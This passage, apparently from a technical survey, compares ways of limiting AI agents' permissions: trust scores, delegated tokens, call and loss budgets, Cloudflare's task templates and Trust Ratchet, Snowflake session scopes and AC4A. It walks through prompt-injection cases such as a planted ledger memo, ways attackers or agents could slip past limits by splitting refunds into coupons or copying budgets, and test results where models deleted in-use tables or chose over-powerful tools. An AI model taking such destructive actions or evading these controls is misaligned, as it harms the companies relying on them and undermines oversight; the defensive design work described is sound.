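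| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

The researchers ran each condition only once. A 40-point fall in successful attacks is much too large to be chance, but some of the smaller differences might not appear in a second run. For example, the 3.1-point loss on AgentDojo is three tasks out of 97, and the 11.7 points on InjecAgent are about six cases out of 51.

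The policies could have had gaps despite the two zeros. Some attacks succeeded against GPT-4o under the same kind of fixed policies. In some of these, the attacker chose an argument that the policy didn't protect, or the malicious value arrived through a field that nobody had labeled. In others, the attacker only asked the agent to write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. GPT-5.4 happened not to fall for any attack that the policies would have let through. A determined attacker who knew which fields the policy trusted might do better than the benchmarks' standard attacks.

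The policies also benefited from knowledge of the tasks that a real company wouldn't have, since it must write its policy before it knows what every user will ask. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks, and the InjecAgent policy drew on a list of the right tool for each task. They did freeze the policies before the tests and included no rules against particular attacks, so they didn't simply fit the policies to the answers.

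Their comparison with Progent, another system that checks tool calls against a policy, has the same difficulty. Progent completed 68.04% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and 59.64% of the attacked ones, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap with GPT-4o. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also report fewer successful attacks with AgentCap. However, the model performing each task also wrote Progent's policies during it, while people had prepared AgentCap's in advance. Progent often allowed only the values the model had anticipated, which blocked legitimate calls. Some of AgentCap's lead may therefore come from better policies, and testing both systems with the same hand-written policies would show how much.

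### A deletion that no agent could make

Each token has so many conditions that two reasonable rules can conflict. AgentCap's analyzer checks a policy for such conflicts before a company starts using it. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because one rule required the agent to hold another capability first and a second rule prohibited holding both.

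This error would have blocked legitimate work without exposing any data, but an administrator in a hurry might respond by removing both rules. The researchers found a similar pattern in their banking policy and corrected it before the final analysis. The analyzer then confirmed that agents could complete all six listed banking workflows.

It also checks for combinations of capabilities that are too permissive, such as reading sensitive data while being able to send messages outside the company. Eight capabilities form 28 pairs, which a person could check by hand, but 100 would form 4,950. A tool like this makes separate rules for each action much easier to manage, although it can't detect whether the policy's author has trusted the wrong source.

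### How one refusal can stop payments

AgentCap's trust score starts at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the current score and 1, while an anomaly removes 30% of the score:

after a normal outcome, t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t);
after an anomaly, t′ = 0.7t.

One anomaly therefore lowers a new agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56. A second lowers it to 0.392, and the agent loses write access. A third lowers it to 0.274, below the 0.3 threshold for revoking all access and putting the agent in the sandbox.

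The example payment rule requires 0.8, so a new agent can't make payments after a single anomaly. To recover, it needs n normal outcomes such that

0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20,

where 0.44 is the gap after the anomaly and 0.20 is the largest gap the rule allows. The smallest such n is 79. A long good record doesn't help much, because even a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.7, and the agent then needs 41 normal outcomes.

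AgentCap counts its own refusals as anomalies. If an honest agent tries to pay a recipient who is named only in an invoice, AgentCap refuses, and that refusal also blocks the agent's next payment to somebody the user has named. An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction that AgentCap is certain to refuse. The attacker would steal nothing, but for dozens of actions afterwards the agent would be unable to pay anyone.

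The researchers tested 23 settings for the score and report that AgentCap never refused the one legitimate request in each trial. Some settings started agents at a score of 0.6 or 0.7, which the payment rule would have rejected immediately. The legitimate request must therefore have had a lower threshold than the payment rule, so the test doesn't answer this concern.

Unlike Microsoft's and AWS's trust tiers, AgentCap's score can only reduce an agent's authority. An agent with a score of 0.99 still gets a 30-second token for one payment. This limits the damage when a score is too high, but an agent whose score is too low can still be blocked from useful work.

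### Why call budgets add up

An agent can give a helper a child token with some of its authority. AgentCap requires the child to keep the same action and resource. If the parent's token has expiry e, budget b and d remaining levels of delegation, the child's values must satisfy

e′ ≤ e, b′ ≤ b and d′ < d.

In the controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session.

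Comparing each child's token with its parent's is enough to enforce limits on expiry and access. If the parent's token expires at 5 p.m. and five helpers get the same expiry, they all lose access at 5 p.m. If the five helpers may each read only the same folder, together they can still read only that folder.

Call budgets are different because they add up. Suppose a parent with a budget of b = 10 calls gives each of five helpers a budget of b′ = 10. Every helper satisfies b′ ≤ b, but together they can make 50 calls, and the parent may still have its own ten.

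AgentCap's published rule doesn't prevent this. The gateway compares each child's limits with a snapshot of its parent's limits taken at delegation, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe no count that the helpers share. A company that uses AgentCap with several helpers should test whether a call by one reduces what the others can do.

One solution is to divide the budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that the total stays within the original budget if every agent A satisfies

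c_A + (sum of its helpers' budgets) ≤ B_A,

where c_A is what A spends itself and B_A is its budget. The proof starts with agents that have no helpers, which can't spend more than their own budgets. An agent one level up then spends c_A, and its helpers spend at most the budgets it gave them, so the total is at most B_A. The same step works at every level up to the first agent. With ten calls, a parent could give two to each of five helpers and keep none.

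In the software that *Concordat* (2026) describes, an agent's allowance shrinks by the amount it gives to a helper. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with ten calls could "give" a helper minus five and end up with fifteen. The developers fixed this in the next version. In *L3M* (2026), an agent lends the helper its budget. The agent can't lend more than it has left, and it gets the loan back when the helper finishes.

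If a budget is divided among helpers, a busy helper can't use what the others leave over. A shared budget avoids this, but one runaway helper can use it all up, as with GitHub's hourly request limit. *FactGate* (2026), which limits how much data agents can extract from a database, counts everything a task and its helpers extract against one budget. It counts the same fact only once, even if a parent and its helper both ask for it.

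*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a session budget that the surrounding infrastructure tracks, with a separate limit for irreversible effects. A company could then allow many harmless calls but very few deletions.

Either method has to survive a crash. If a computer fails after transferring ten calls to a helper but before subtracting them from the parent, both may be able to use the same ten calls. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore has the system move a budget from one agent to another and never copy it. KeyKOS handled the basic problem decades earlier by counting a helper's processor time against every meter above it.

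### Macaroons and CAPMAS

An agent can add restrictions to some tokens without contacting the server that issued them. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, allow this with a list of restrictions called caveats and a signature that changes whenever someone adds a caveat. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons to pass authority between agents.

The signature relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and some text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work backward from the code to the key. Suppose a server issues a macaroon for request 123, and two agents then restrict it to reading project data:

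1. The server computes s₀ = HMAC(secret key, "request 123").
2. The first agent adds "projects only" and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "projects only").
3. The second agent adds "read only" and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only").

The next agent receives the three pieces of text and s₂. It can add another restriction by using s₂ as the key. It can't remove "read only" without s₁, which it doesn't have. The server knows the secret key, so it can repeat the whole calculation and detect any change.

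In one CAPMAS example, a user asks for the salary of the person who leads Project Phoenix. A coordinating agent copies its macaroon, restricts the copy to the projects service and gives it to a helper that finds the leader's name. It then makes another copy for the personnel service, where a second helper looks up the salary. The coordinator's macaroon stays unchanged.

That makes copying convenient for access and expiry but unsuitable for a call budget. If the original had a caveat allowing ten calls, each copy would have it too, and a service that counted each copy's calls separately would allow ten on each. The caveats that CAPMAS requires cover expiry, recipients and permitted operations, but not the number of calls.

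CAPMAS could add a shared call count fairly easily. Before a service acts, it has the central server verify the macaroon, and every copy carries the same request number. The server, which can already revoke a whole request at once, could count all calls under that number.

Veski and colleagues found that adding a caveat took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for getting a narrower token through the standard OAuth exchange. Users would hardly notice the difference, because a request took 10.8 seconds on average in ten complete runs, and the language model accounted for about ten of those seconds. The researchers expect the savings to matter more when models are faster and more agents work together.

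CAPMAS also chooses the initial permissions automatically, by matching the user's question to descriptions of the available operations. With more than 3,100 operations available, it found the complete set that a task needed about 91% of the time, and it removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that an agent would have had with all of the user's rights. The other 9% or so of requests would start without a permission they needed, so a company would need a safe way to add it.

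### A proposed internet standard

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a common format for tokens whose permissions agents can narrow themselves. Niyikiza submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. He revised it in June 2026, but the IETF hasn't adopted it.

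The tokens list the tools an agent may use and can restrict each argument passed to them. In one example, a parent token allows an agent to search an index and read any file in a data folder for an hour. The child token allows it to read only one report from that folder and expires about half an hour earlier. A bank could issue a token that allows payments only to Maria. The token wouldn't show where her name came from, so somebody would still have to check the source before creating the token.

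Checking that a child's rule is narrower than its parent's can be difficult. Suppose the parent allows amounts below $10,000. A child's rule could repeat that condition and then add "or below $1,000,000", which raises the limit a hundredfold. The draft therefore requires parentheses around each added condition, so that an "or" can't override the original limit. For some kinds of rule, it accepts only an exact copy of the parent's, even though this rejects some rules that are narrower.

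A child token can't expire later than its parent or grant wider access. The draft doesn't limit how many times an agent can make a permitted call, and Niyikiza recommends separate rate limits for that. This division is sensible because a service can check access and expiry from the tokens alone, but to enforce a shared budget it also has to know how many calls every other helper has already made.

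A reviewer named Neil raised a related problem on the OAuth mailing list. Creating a child token leaves the parent token unchanged and valid. Neil asked what would stop an agent at the end of a chain from sending an earlier token back to one of the agents above it. The final agent must prove that it holds the right cryptographic key when it calls a tool, but he couldn't see an equivalent check on the tokens in between.

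### Budgets counted in possible losses

A call budget treats a ten-dollar refund and the deletion of a database as equal. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, counts possible losses instead. Before an agent acts, the system estimates how much more the action could cost than a safe alternative, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve. It then adds a margin for error:

reserve = estimated extra loss + margin.

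If the reserve fits in the remaining budget, the system subtracts it and issues a token for that exact action. Otherwise, it carries out the safe alternative or asks a person. The margin makes the budget fall faster than it would if the system subtracted only expected losses.

The margins are meant to keep total losses below total reserves. If the chance that action i's loss exceeds its reserve is at most αᵢ, the chance that at least one loss exceeds its reserve is at most the sum of the αᵢ. To keep that sum to 5% over 100 actions, each reserve has to cover its action's loss 99.95% of the time. Chen had not yet checked this on separate data, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the loss estimates are.

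Agents working for the same customer share one account, and the system checks and subtracts each reserve in a single step. This prevents two agents from spending the same money, which copied call budgets would allow.

An agent might still evade the limit by splitting a large action into small ones. In one test, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 and didn't fit a budget of 500. Ten $50 coupons cost the company the same amount, but each was small enough to need no reserve, so all ten went through. Chen fixed this by adding up the amounts for each customer. If E is the customer's total, the reserve is

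1.5 × (E − 50) for totals above $50, and zero otherwise.

Ten coupons then need 1.5 × 450 = 675, the same as the refund. If the agent requested them one by one, seven would still fit, because 1.5 × 300 = 450. Chen therefore calculates the total for the whole set before allowing any of it, which works only if the system can detect that more coupons are coming.

Separate accounts for each customer also don't limit the total an agent can give away. The first $50 for every customer needs no reserve, so under this rule alone an agent could send a $50 coupon to each of 10,000 customers and give away $500,000. The company would need a second limit on the total.

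The best evidence for counting losses comes from a simulation of five customer-service cases. Without limits, the average loss was $302. A fixed cap on each action reduced it to $287 and released about 75% of the agent's authority, weighted by how consequential the actions were. A loss budget of 700 reduced it to $147 and released 77%. This suggests that a loss budget can prevent more harm than a fixed cap without blocking more work, but Chen designed both the cases and the loss estimates.

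The database tests are less encouraging. Chen recorded 360 attempts by three models to do cleanup and repair work, then replayed them with different budgets. With budgets up to 5,250, the system allowed no risky changes and no losses occurred. At 6,500, agents carried out a destructive action in 53% of the attempts, and the average loss was $947, compared with roughly $1,075 without limits.

Chen also ran the three models live on two tasks, for 150 runs. With a budget of 500, the system prevented every loss in all 30 runs. That was almost inevitable, because the two harmful actions needed reserves of about 5,750 and 6,400. A simple ban on both would have worked just as well. With a budget of 6,500, each of the two GPT models deleted an in-use table in all five of its runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five.

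The reserves also didn't match the actual damage well. Deleting the wrong rows caused a loss of $700 and deleting the table caused a loss of $1,350, but deleting the rows required about 90% as much reserve because the margins were large enough to obscure most of the difference.

A loss budget limits both how much an agent does and which actions it can take. If a company raises the budget from 500 to 6,500 so that an agent can issue more refunds, the agent may also be able to delete a table. The company could avoid this by keeping the larger budget for refunds and leaving table deletion out of the agent's access scope.

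## Cloudflare's Agent Access Model: permissions tied to a task

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, proposes setting an agent's permissions before a task starts and only reducing them afterward, whereas AgentCap decides what an agent may do one action at a time. The design comes from Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, which Cloudflare published in August 2026. Each set of permissions covers one run of one task, so an agent that reconciles a company's accounts tonight needs a new set to do it again tomorrow.

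### From a template to a credential

An agent gets and keeps its permissions in five steps:

1. A person writes a template once for each kind of task. A reconciliation template might allow the agent to read three tables and post to one channel.
2. When a run starts, an access engine keeps only the permissions that appear in the template and that both the user and the agent service already have. It also applies any rules from the owners of the data.
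3. An identity broker issues a credential for those permissions, which expires no later than the task ends.
4. Two checkpoints examine what the agent does. The harness, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls, checks the operation, resource and recipient. A network filter checks where each connection goes.
5. A long task can renew its credential, but renewal can't add permissions or extend the task's maximum lifetime, so a stuck agent can't keep itself running.

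The run gets at most the permissions that the template, the service and the user have in common, much as an AWS session policy narrows a role. Suppose the template lists three tables, the service can read every table in the company, and the user can read only two of those three. The run can then read only those two, and the reconciliation may fail even though somebody approved the template.

The rule is awkward for an agent that serves a team. If Alice can see revenue figures and Bob can't, an agent limited to what both can see is less useful to Alice, but one that uses her access might reveal the figures to Bob. Silverlock considers this problem unsolved and limits the model to tasks with one fixed source of authority.

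The credential works only with a secret key, which the harness holds and never gives to the model, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it. The standard Silverlock suggests for this proves which address a request is going to, but not what the request contains. The harness therefore has to freeze the complete request before checking it and then send exactly that version. Otherwise an agent could get approval to pay one person and then pay another.

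The two checkpoints should fail independently, so that the network filter can still stop a request that a faulty harness lets through. But the filter can often check only a request's destination. A template for the PocketOS agent's work in staging would probably have allowed connections to Railway. If the agent had sent its deletion request directly, with the token it had found, the filter might have allowed it.

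### The Trust Ratchet

An agent that can both read a customer's account and send messages can leak the account data. Cloudflare's "Trust Ratchet" lets the agent read the data and then takes away its ability to send that data elsewhere. The policy lists in advance which events are protected and which permissions each one removes for the rest of the task.

An agent may have several helpers working at once, so the order matters:

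1. The agent requests protected data. The harness fetches it but doesn't show it to the model yet.
2. The harness and the network filter switch to the restricted permissions, stop work that relied on the old ones, and close or recheck open connections.
3. When every checkpoint has confirmed the change, the harness releases the data. If one doesn't confirm, the data stays locked.

Without the wait, a helper could send the data out before the network filter changed. However, one stalled checkpoint can stop a legitimate task.

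Nobody can restore the removed permissions while the task is running, even by approving a request. They return only in a newly authorized task. If the protected data goes into the new task, that task starts with the same restrictions unless an authorized step declassifies the data first.

*Lingering Authority* (2026), a design for coding agents, also removes permissions during a task, but for a different reason. It gives an agent access to a file for one part of its work and withdraws that access when the part is finished, which would prevent the agent from changing the file later by mistake. It wouldn't stop a leak, because the agent would already have read the file.

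### A nightly reconciliation

Silverlock's example is a finance agent that compares a payment processor's settlement report with two company ledgers every night. The template gives the agent ten minutes to fetch the report, read the ledgers and post a summary to the finance channel. The agent can also open a support case for certain exceptions.

The report is protected, so fetching it triggers the ratchet. The agent loses access to the processor and to the support operation, and keeps only the two ledgers and the summary. One ledger contains a memo from an attacker with instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness blocks it. If the agent tries to connect to the support service directly, the network filter blocks that too. The summary has fixed fields for a status and totals and none for free text, so the agent can't put the account history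 there either.

The same restriction blocks legitimate work. Suppose the ledgers show a $12,000 payment that is missing from the report. The agent can discover this only by comparing the ledgers with the report, and by then it has lost the support operation it needs to flag the problem. It also can't download the report again if the first copy turns out to be incomplete. The finance team learns only that the totals differ, so somebody has to search the ledgers for the payment.

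A second task could open the support case, but it would need details that came from protected data, and an authorized step would have to declassify them first. A better template might keep a support form available that accepts only a payment number and an amount. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad ratchet policy will block harmless actions and suggests using those refusals to improve future templates.

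*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a similar rule with a similar drawback. Once a session has combined private data with text from untrusted sources, the agent can't write anywhere public, even after it gives up access to the data. A developer who wants an agent to move private code into a public project would need a special exception or a separate step that cleans the code. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent has to read the same material again.

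### Trust without a score, and calls without a cap

In the Trust Ratchet, Silverlock uses "trust" to mean what a task can still do after the data it has touched, not how reliable the agent is. The agent's past performance doesn't change its permissions. Even after a thousand nights without a mistake, it loses the support operation when it fetches the next report, and if it made a mistake yesterday, it still starts today with everything in the template.

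This makes the permissions easier to predict than those in a score-based system. An operator can list every restricted state beforehand, and an attacker can't use a few refused requests to ruin an honest agent's score, as could happen in AgentCap. But the ratchet won't respond if a new model version makes the agent less accurate, the kind of change AWS's score is meant to catch.

Cloudflare's model sets no limit on how many actions an agent may take. Silverlock mentions rate limits only among the controls that companies tuned for people, which may react too slowly to agents. An agent with permission to read three tables for ten minutes may read each one once or ten thousand times. If a template allowed an agent to delete any workload on a cluster, an agent as fast as Malhotra's could delete about 1,330 in ten minutes, and every deletion would pass both checkpoints. Every tool call goes through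 the harness, so a company could count deletions there, but it would have to add the cap itself.

Parkinson and colleagues do include a budget that refills over time. Holding extra permissions draws it down, and riskier permissions draw it down faster. In their example the budget holds 600 units and gains five a minute, so the agent can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour. Holding permission to read and write one public project uses 12 units a minute, whether the agent makes one change in that minute or a thousand, so the budget works more like a lifetime limit than a throughput limit. Like Cloudflare's model, it is an untested proposal, and the numbers are only illustrative.

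Silverlock calls the Agent Access Model a reference architecture and reports no test of it, so it is hard to know how many leaks the ratchet would stop or how many legitimate tasks it would interrupt. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, since it sells network controls and is piloting *WriteGuard*, a product for controlling what agents can change, with selected customers.

### Who decides what a task needs

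A template's quality depends on how well its author knows the task. Silverlock expects some authors to allow too much to avoid support requests. His "Grant Review Loop" looks for permissions that many successful runs never used, and for repeated refusals that coincide with failed work. It then proposes a change, which a person can approve for future runs.

Neither sign is conclusive. A permission to restore a backup may go unused for 200 nights and be essential on the next one. An attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks like a normal part of the job. *Aletheia* (2026) checks coding agents' permissions more directly, by removing a permission, running the task again and seeing whether it still passes its tests. This works well if the tests cover everything the task is supposed to do, including what happens when something breaks.

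Sometimes a task has no single smallest set of permissions, because it can succeed with either of two sets, neither of which contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) recommends showing these alternatives to the person who approves the grant. Ranking them on a single scale can hide the difference. Microsoft's scale, for instance, assigns the same level to a grant that reaches 11 operations and one that reaches 355.

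### Predicting permissions from the request

A program could choose the permissions by reading the user's request. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 invented requests at a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. An agent gets a permission only if three layers all allow it:

1. The department's fixed ceiling includes the permission.
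2. A classifier predicts that the request needs it.
3. No rule forbids it in combination with another permission, such as reading a database and sending web requests.

Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, he gave Claude Haiku 4.5 six examples and the same test:

| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
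| Requests given an unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Requests denied a needed permission | 21% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that real use would require fewer than 10% of requests to lack a needed permission and average precision (the share of granted permissions that requests needed) to be at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Haiku came close to meeting the first, and with only 100 test requests, its true rate of requests lacking a needed permission could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%. But its precision at that setting was only 0.842.

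The classifier still removed far more access than the department ceilings did. Weighted by risk, the ceilings alone removed 27.9% of all possible permissions, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. That figure includes needed permissions removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With both layers, 23 of the 100 requests were missing at least one permission they needed.

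The rules against forbidden combinations of permissions made no difference when the classifier was working. Without it, they blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in the data department. Only one of the 57 needed both permissions in the forbidden pair. The rules blocked the other 56 because the department's ceiling happened to include both. Removing one permission only after an agent had used the other would have allowed those 56 tasks. Cloudflare's ratchet works this way, so the result is some evidence for its design, though Noyan didn't run that version.

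No agent carried out any of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have failed. For example, an agent without database access might have found the answer in a document. Every request was also harmless, but an attacker who could change the wording of a request might get the classifier to grant more access than the task needed.

Larger models have trouble with this too. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a study in which ten leading models showed substantial over-privilege, with more errors when requests were incomplete. In another study it describes, leading models both withheld necessary access and granted unnecessary access. Making a model more cautious can't correct both errors, because the model would withhold even more of the access that tasks need. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) similarly concludes that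 an agent's authority can't be controlled with a single setting.

Another approach is to predict what the user would allow. A model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) matched users' choices 94.4% of the time for high-confidence predictions, and 66.9% of the time when it had no record of a user's earlier choices. But the same research found that people often allow too much, so a model that predicted their choices perfectly would also allow too much.

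### Asking the user: AC4A

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) leaves the choice of permissions to the user and focuses on enforcing them. Each application describes its data as a tree. A calendar, for example, has years that contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. When an agent makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the ones the user has granted and refuses the call if anything is left. On web pages, AC4A hides the parts that the agent isn't allowed to see.

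In one demonstration, an agent looks for a free day in June and books a flight. The user has to let it read the June calendar, read flight information, book one particular flight and read a credit card. Each permission is narrow, so the agent can't read the July calendar or add an event. But four decisions are a lot for one flight, and a busy user might prefer to allow everything.

AC4A therefore has four ways to handle a refusal. The agent can ask for the permission, look for a way around the refusal, or have a language model suggest the permission for the user to confirm. In the fourth mode, called YOLO, the language model grants the permission itself. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a record of what happened.

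AC4A's permissions last until somebody removes them. If a user lets an agent change a meeting on a particular date, the agent could use the same permission a week later to delete a different event on that date. Cloudflare's task credential would have expired by then. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a game and on the flight booking, but they give no error rates and don't measure how many tasks agents complete with it. They also leave open how to find the right permissions for a task.

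### Snowflake's ceiling on agent sessions

Snowflake, which stores and analyzes companies' data, has made a simpler limit generally available. An administrator writes a Restricted Session Scope, and an agent gets only the permissions that appear in both that scope and the user's own roles. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) dates the administrators' version to 3 September and the version for individual users to 14 September.

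In one of Snowflake's examples, agents can read data throughout the account but write only to a test database. They also can't use administrator roles or the role that reveals personal information. A user can narrow these permissions for one session, for instance by making it read-only, but can't widen them. The scope limits only access, and the company's announcement mentions no cap on queries and no expiry time.

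A scope usually covers all of an agent's sessions, whatever the task, so it is broader than a Cloudflare template. According to Snowflake's *Agent identity*, an application can get closer to task permissions by requesting a separate token for each task and attaching a scope to it. Snowflake applies its ceiling for agents only if it detects that an agent is active. A session that uses only an ordinary access token doesn't count as an agent session, so an agent that finds such a token could have all of the token owner's rights.

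Administrators can also widen access by accident. In Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*, a policy set for one user replaces the account-wide policy for that user. If the account-wide policy blocks a role that reveals personal information, and an administrator gives one analyst a separate policy without repeating the block, the analyst's agent can use that role. Cloudflare's intersection would have kept the role blocked.

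### Narrow grants and broad grants

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of the drawbacks of tight restrictions in *Permission Denied*. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then with limited network access, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Under the restrictions, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Agents that failed usually ran out of time or produced a wrong solution; they rarely stopped early.

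These losses are probably larger than a good template would cause. Every task had the same policy, which made seven of the 89 impossible, and a template could have allowed what those seven needed. The agents also didn't know about the restrictions until something failed. If the harness had given them a list of the missing permissions, they might have wasted less time.

Broad grants are also risky because agents use authority they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave 11 models a choice between a weaker tool that was sufficient for the task and a more powerful one. Six used more power than necessary in over 30% of cases, and they did so more often after the weaker tool had failed. Leaving the powerful tool out of a template prevents this, but telling the agent to prefer the weaker one may not.

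Companies rarely trim broad grants afterward. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis in which cloud accounts and programs used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more than they needed. The GitHub study dates from 2022, before read-only access became the default for new organizations, so the share may be lower now. But an unneeded permission usually causes no trouble until an agent misuses it, whereas someone who lacks a permission complains the same day.

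This favors starting with narrow permissions and adding to them, as many of Snowflake's early customers did with read-only access. Adding permissions has to be quick, though. If 23% of tasks lacked a permission, as in Noyan's test, a company running 200 tasks a day would have 46 requests to review. At five minutes each, they would take almost four hours, and the reviewer would probably start approving them without much thought.

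A company could reduce the burden by being strict only where a mistake would be serious. Noyan's classifier, for example, requires more confidence to grant a risky permission than a harmless one. An agent could then read public documents even if the classifier wasn't sure it needed them, but would have to ask before emailing a customer.
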